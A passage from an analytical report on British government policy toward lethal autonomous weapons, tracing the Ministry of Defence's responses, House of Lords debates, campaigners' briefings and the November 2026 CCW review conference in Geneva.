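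The Ministry of Defence could present itself as already doing most of this. The draft articles Britain had co-sponsored in March 2023 included measures against weapons that by their nature cannot be used lawfully. In May, Britain had joined 51 other states in a statement recognising that the law already rules out some weapons. It had also just agreed to a new mandate for the CCW's expert group to draft "elements of an instrument" without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be. The committee had left that question open too, which made its recommendation easy to fit into existing policy.

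The ministry did not change its position on new law or on the forum for negotiating it. It called international humanitarian law an "effective, proven and technology-agnostic framework" and the CCW the most appropriate place to negotiate. There is a reasonable case for the CCW, since rules that Russia had agreed to would be worth more to Britain than rules that bound only Britain and its friends, and a consensus forum might produce such rules. But Russia had been using the same forum to prevent them, and the ministry offered no plan for what to do if that continued.

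### The ethics panel and public debate

The committee got something concrete on the AI Ethics Advisory Panel, on which Moyes sat. Article 36 had made no specific request about the panel, but Minor had asked the government to hold inclusive discussions in Britain with civil society, academics and the technology sector. The committee responded to the government's assertion that transparency and challenge were central to its approach by saying "we have not found this yet to be the case". It told the ministry to publish the panel's terms of reference, membership, agendas and minutes, along with an annual transparency report. It also wanted the panel's remit to cover autonomous weapons and the practical application of ethical principles in armed conflict.

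The Ministry of Defence conceded that it had "more to do". It promised to publish shortly the panel's terms of reference, its membership and the minutes of its six meetings, and said it was considering regular transparency reports. On the wider remit, it said the existing terms of reference already covered both subjects. That is hard to reconcile with its 2022 statement that the panel had played no part in the policy on lethal autonomous weapons. If the subject had always been within the remit, the ministry had chosen not to use the panel for it. The ministry also reported that in September 2023 the panel had considered how three research projects were applying the ethical principles, which was closer to the practical scrutiny the committee had in mind.

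The committee also said the government must engage with the public. In September Clement-Jones had asked the minister, Cartlidge, how he knew what the public would accept, and Cartlidge had pointed to elections. Lord Lisvane said he was not sure he would let the minister get away with that. The government replied in writing that defence does not usually consult the public at large, though officials do talk to academics and campaigners. This was far less than the open discussion Minor had wanted.

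### Nuclear command and the remaining recommendations

The committee recommended that Britain lead efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The Ministry of Defence promised only that humans would keep political control of British nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which leaves room for AI in those systems. The ministry agreed that operators need proper training before they use autonomous weapons. It would not commit to publishing annual figures for AI spending, because it found this spending hard to separate from the cost of larger programmes.

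The committee recommended that the government benchmark autonomous weapons against the "operation and fallibility" of human-operated systems, which partly matched Keith Dear's argument that humans make mistakes too. The ministry said it would study where AI outperforms people, but that its priority was to get the best from humans and machines working together. Most of the other recommendations concerned data, testing, procurement and the difficulty of hiring AI specialists on civil service pay.

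### Article 36's answer to the new government

Labour won the general election of July 2024, and Article 36 published a briefing for the new government the same month. In *Why the new UK government should support a treaty on autonomous weapons*, Minor (2024) credited the previous government with constructive work in Geneva on the elements of human control, but found it "troubling" that ministers had described a potential treaty as a threat to defence interests and a tool for adversaries. Minor argued that international law depends on states respecting it, so a government that dismisses collective rule-making weakens the whole system. Minor saw a greater danger to Britain in having no specific rules, because states would then race for military advantage and civilians would suffer as a result.

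Minor's summary is slightly harsher than the original, in which the ministry objected to a treaty that would use a definition to ban types of system. But the summary is fair in substance, because the ministry then warned about adversaries exploiting "legal instruments" in general.

The briefing's most effective reply is that Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands, all NATO members, supported a legally binding instrument, as did New Zealand, which belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership with Britain. By then almost 120 states supported one. Governments that face the same Russian threat as Britain had evidently concluded that a treaty was compatible with their defence. Their support doesn't show they were right, and Minor did not explain how a treaty would restrain a state that refused to join, beyond saying that high standards could influence every state's calculations.

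In the briefing, Minor asked the new government to stop speaking against a treaty in terms that undermined international law, build partnerships with states outside its usual alliances, and support negotiations through the General Assembly with whichever states were willing. She also reminded ministers of their own promises. John Healey, by then Defence Secretary, had told the Labour conference in 2021 that the party would "lead moves in the UN" to negotiate arms controls covering AI.

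## British policy and the treaty talks, November 2023 to December 2026

The General Assembly resolution that Moyes had wanted Britain to back came in November 2023, shortly before the committee reported, and was the UN's first on autonomous weapons. Lord Clement-Jones told Parliament that the resolution affirmed that international law applies to these weapons and began consultations among states, and that Britain supported it (Hansard, 2024). Moyes had called such support a test of British leadership, but it was an easy test because agreeing to consultations did not commit Britain to a treaty. *The Machines Aren’t Waiting*, an article from the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, describes the Assembly's several resolutions on the subject as encouraging further dialogue.

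### The Lords debate of April 2024

The House of Lords debated the committee's report on 19 April 2024. Lord Lisvane gave the government's response "two cheers". He welcomed its commitment to meaningful human control and its acceptance that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. But he was unconvinced by its reasons for refusing a definition, and he complained that ministers had accepted the need to answer to Parliament without showing how they would do so. He also wanted Britain to press for early agreement on an international instrument. Lord Mitchell called the response "tepid and, on occasion, wrong".

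Lisvane, Clement-Jones and Baroness Hodgson all cited reports that Israel was using AI to find targets in Gaza. Hodgson mentioned a system called Lavender, whose users reportedly spent 20 seconds on each target. These reports are alarming, but they are a weak argument for the treaty Article 36 wanted, because it would not cover software whose targets a person approves, even if they do so hastily.

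Lord Houghton, by contrast, worried about undue caution and asked the minister to make sure it did not hold back progress. He said some expert witnesses "seemed to earn their living" by turning a practical problem of battlefield management into an enormously complicated ethical one. He thought the armed forces of "more civilised societies" already regulated lethal force remarkably well. Lord Hamilton went further and distanced himself from part of the report he had signed, saying he was certain states would not tighten humanitarian law.

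Hamilton also wondered why the committee had heard from so many people connected with Stop Killer Robots. When peers asked them about Phalanx, the Royal Navy's defensive gun, they had said their objections did not apply to it. This is consistent with Moyes's acceptance of missile defence, though Hamilton seems to have thought it weakened their case. Hamilton said Phalanx could run as "a completely automated weapons system". Just over an hour later, the minister repeated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons.

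Earl Attlee made the argument that was hardest for supporters of a treaty to answer. Both sides in Ukraine were jamming the radio links to each other's drones. He said an army fighting for survival would have to use drones that could find and attack targets by themselves, if it had them, because its other drones would be useless. Article 36's rules on use leave some room for this, because before a drone loses its link, a commander can limit where and for how long it will search. But the proposed ban on anti-personnel systems would make an army give up any such drones that hunted infantry, even when its other drones were jammed.

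Attlee also gave an example of what could go wrong, in which a drone finds an enemy armoured unit with its vehicles parked in a square, in the open and without camouflage, while the crews sit around campfires a few hundred metres away. An officer who had read the intelligence reports would realise that the unit had given up, but the drone might not. Clement-Jones thought that Attlee had argued against himself, but the two examples are compatible because armies can have strong reasons to use a weapon that will sometimes kill people who have stopped fighting.

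The Earl of Minto, a defence minister, replied for the government. He said that a definition would not make anyone's use of these weapons more lawful, and that states which ignored the law could use a definition to constrain those which obeyed it. For the same reason he rejected the committee's call for swift agreement on an international instrument, which he said would be "a gift to our adversaries". His reply was harsher than the written response two months earlier, and odd for a government taking part in the CCW group's work on elements of an instrument.

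Minto promised that British forces would always have "context-appropriate human involvement and, therefore, meaningful human control". He did not explain why such involvement would amount to meaningful human control, which Article 36 had meant to find out with its twelve questions. Clement-Jones had asked whether the government would answer the call by the UN Secretary-General and the Red Cross for states to negotiate a binding treaty by 2026. He had also asked how new law would threaten British defence. Minto said he did not have time to answer these questions and would reply by letter.

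He said the ministry had just published the AI Ethics Advisory Panel's papers, as it had promised in February. He added that it would publish its governance, accountability and reporting arrangements for military AI during 2024.

Baroness Anderson of Stoke-on-Trent, who had briefly sat on the committee, spoke for Labour. She thought the lack of an agreed definition must make it harder to work with allies and industry, and asked whether the government would consider an agreed framework instead. She also asked how humans would remain accountable if some weapons became fully autonomous, which she considered increasingly likely. She did not say whether Labour wanted a treaty.

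### Labour in office

In September 2024 Keir Starmer, the new prime minister, told the General Assembly that states were deploying AI for military use "without agreed rules" and that Britain would lead again. Moyes (2025), in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, compared these words with what British officials did over the following year. Asked in October 2024 whether they supported a treaty, ministers did not say yes or no. The defence minister who replied cited the CCW group's mandate and said that Britain was working "constructively and proactively" to fulfil it. This was more polite than calling a treaty a gift to adversaries, the sort of language Minor had asked the new government in July to stop using, but the position was much the same.

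Minor had also asked Britain to support negotiations through the General Assembly. At UN discussions in New York in May 2025, Britain instead helped to lead a joint statement that called the CCW "the international community's best opportunity to make progress". Moyes believed the statement's real purpose was to prevent states from taking up the issue anywhere but Geneva. This is a campaigner's interpretation, but it fits what ministers had been saying about the CCW since 2023.

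Four months later, in September 2025, Britain had a chance to advance the talks in Geneva. The Netherlands, which chaired the CCW's expert group, had been revising a "rolling text" of possible elements since 2024. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports Brazil's announcement, on behalf of 42 countries, that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations and that they were ready to begin. France, Germany and New Zealand joined the statement, but Britain did not. Moyes counted fourteen NATO members in the group, though his list has sixteen.

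Britain would have risked little by joining, since it could still have blocked a protocol it disliked. The draft required "appropriate human judgement and control", which is close to what Britain says it already does. It also left out the ban on anti-personnel systems, which was half of the prohibition Article 36 had proposed to the committee. Moyes regretted the omission and thought states unlikely to correct it soon, but he wanted negotiations to start anyway. Britain was still not ready to begin negotiations.

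Moyes blamed the "knee-jerk anxiety of its bureaucracy" and a lack of political direction. A more charitable explanation is that officials still feared, as the ministry had in 2024, that negotiations would end in a ban on weapons Britain might want. But that fear would be a reason to help shape the text, and 42 other countries had just offered a way to do so in the forum Britain preferred.

The group's mandate ran to the end of 2026, so he did not expect negotiations before 2027. He thought it "possible (bordering on likely)" that Russia, the United States or others would veto them or insist on something other than a legal instrument.

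### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Automated Decision Research counted more than 70 states that had accepted the group's work as a basis for negotiations by early September 2026. The group then agreed on a set of elements, in a report that treaty supporters considered badly weakened. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, but not Britain, proposed turning this work into a protocol. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reported that the seven states wanted 25 days of negotiation in 2027, spread over three sessions, and a draft by the end of that year. They did not specify any prohibitions.

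The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November to decide what to do about autonomous weapons. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, urged states to agree on binding rules and to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. These are essentially the two bans Minor had put to the House of Lords in 2023. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) also reported that, by Stop Killer Robots' count, 130 countries favoured a legally binding instrument and only about a dozen, including the United States, Russia and Israel, opposed one.

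Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a lower figure. The two numbers probably measure different things, since the earlier one covers countries worldwide and the CCW has only 128 parties. Even 98 states would be about three quarters of the parties, but a single objection was enough to stop them.

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. The most detailed account of what followed comes from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and relied partly on what delegates said in the corridors. In this account the main proposal shrank in stages:

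- Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. A dozen states wanted to finish in one year.
- By Thursday evening, the key words were in square brackets, the usual sign that states disagree. The alternatives included "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol".
- On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law. Few delegates seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
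- During the night, this became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, at first "with the presumption of a protocol" and then without it.
- At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

In his headline, Løvold blames both Russia and the United States, and he says that both had gradually weakened the text. But in his account of the last hours, only Russia objects. Its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had sent no instructions allowing negotiations of any kind. Julien Thoni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, confirmed part of this. In The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), he said that some countries, which he did not name, had objected to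 "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate".

The change of verb probably matters less than the loss of the word "protocol". A protocol binds the states that join it, whereas "an instrument" could be a set of guidelines. States have until 2028 to produce an instrument and have not yet decided whether it will be binding.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The optimistic view has some support, since the 2023 mandate asked the expert group only to formulate *elements* of an instrument, and states have now agreed to write the instrument itself. Stop Killer Robots criticised the result as a "watered-down mandate that fails to chart a clear path" to a binding treaty. Its director, Nicole van Rooijen, warned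 that delay would put civilians at risk while armies were already using the technology.

Thoni expected the work to distinguish weapons that humanitarian law already forbids from those it allows but states could regulate. If the bans can cover only weapons that existing law already forbids, they will not include the ban on anti-personnel systems that Article 36 wanted.

The CCW decides by consensus, so Britain accepted this outcome along with every other state party. The House of Lords committee had recommended roughly the same thing in 2023, an international instrument whose legal force states would settle later. Minto had called that idea a gift to Britain's adversaries. The new mandate still requires very little of Britain. It keeps the talks in Geneva, as both Conservative and Labour ministers wanted, and lets the government keep postponing a decision on whether it would accept a treaty.

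Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people from these weapons would now have to seek a treaty elsewhere. Minor had recommended the General Assembly in 2023 for much the same reason, though a majority there could not make Russia or the United States join the resulting treaty.

As Moyes warned in September 2025, states ended up with something other than a mandate for a legal instrument. He also told the peers that there would be an international legal instrument by mid-2028 at the latest. That now looks doubtful, because the two years that states have given themselves in Geneva run until about November 2028.
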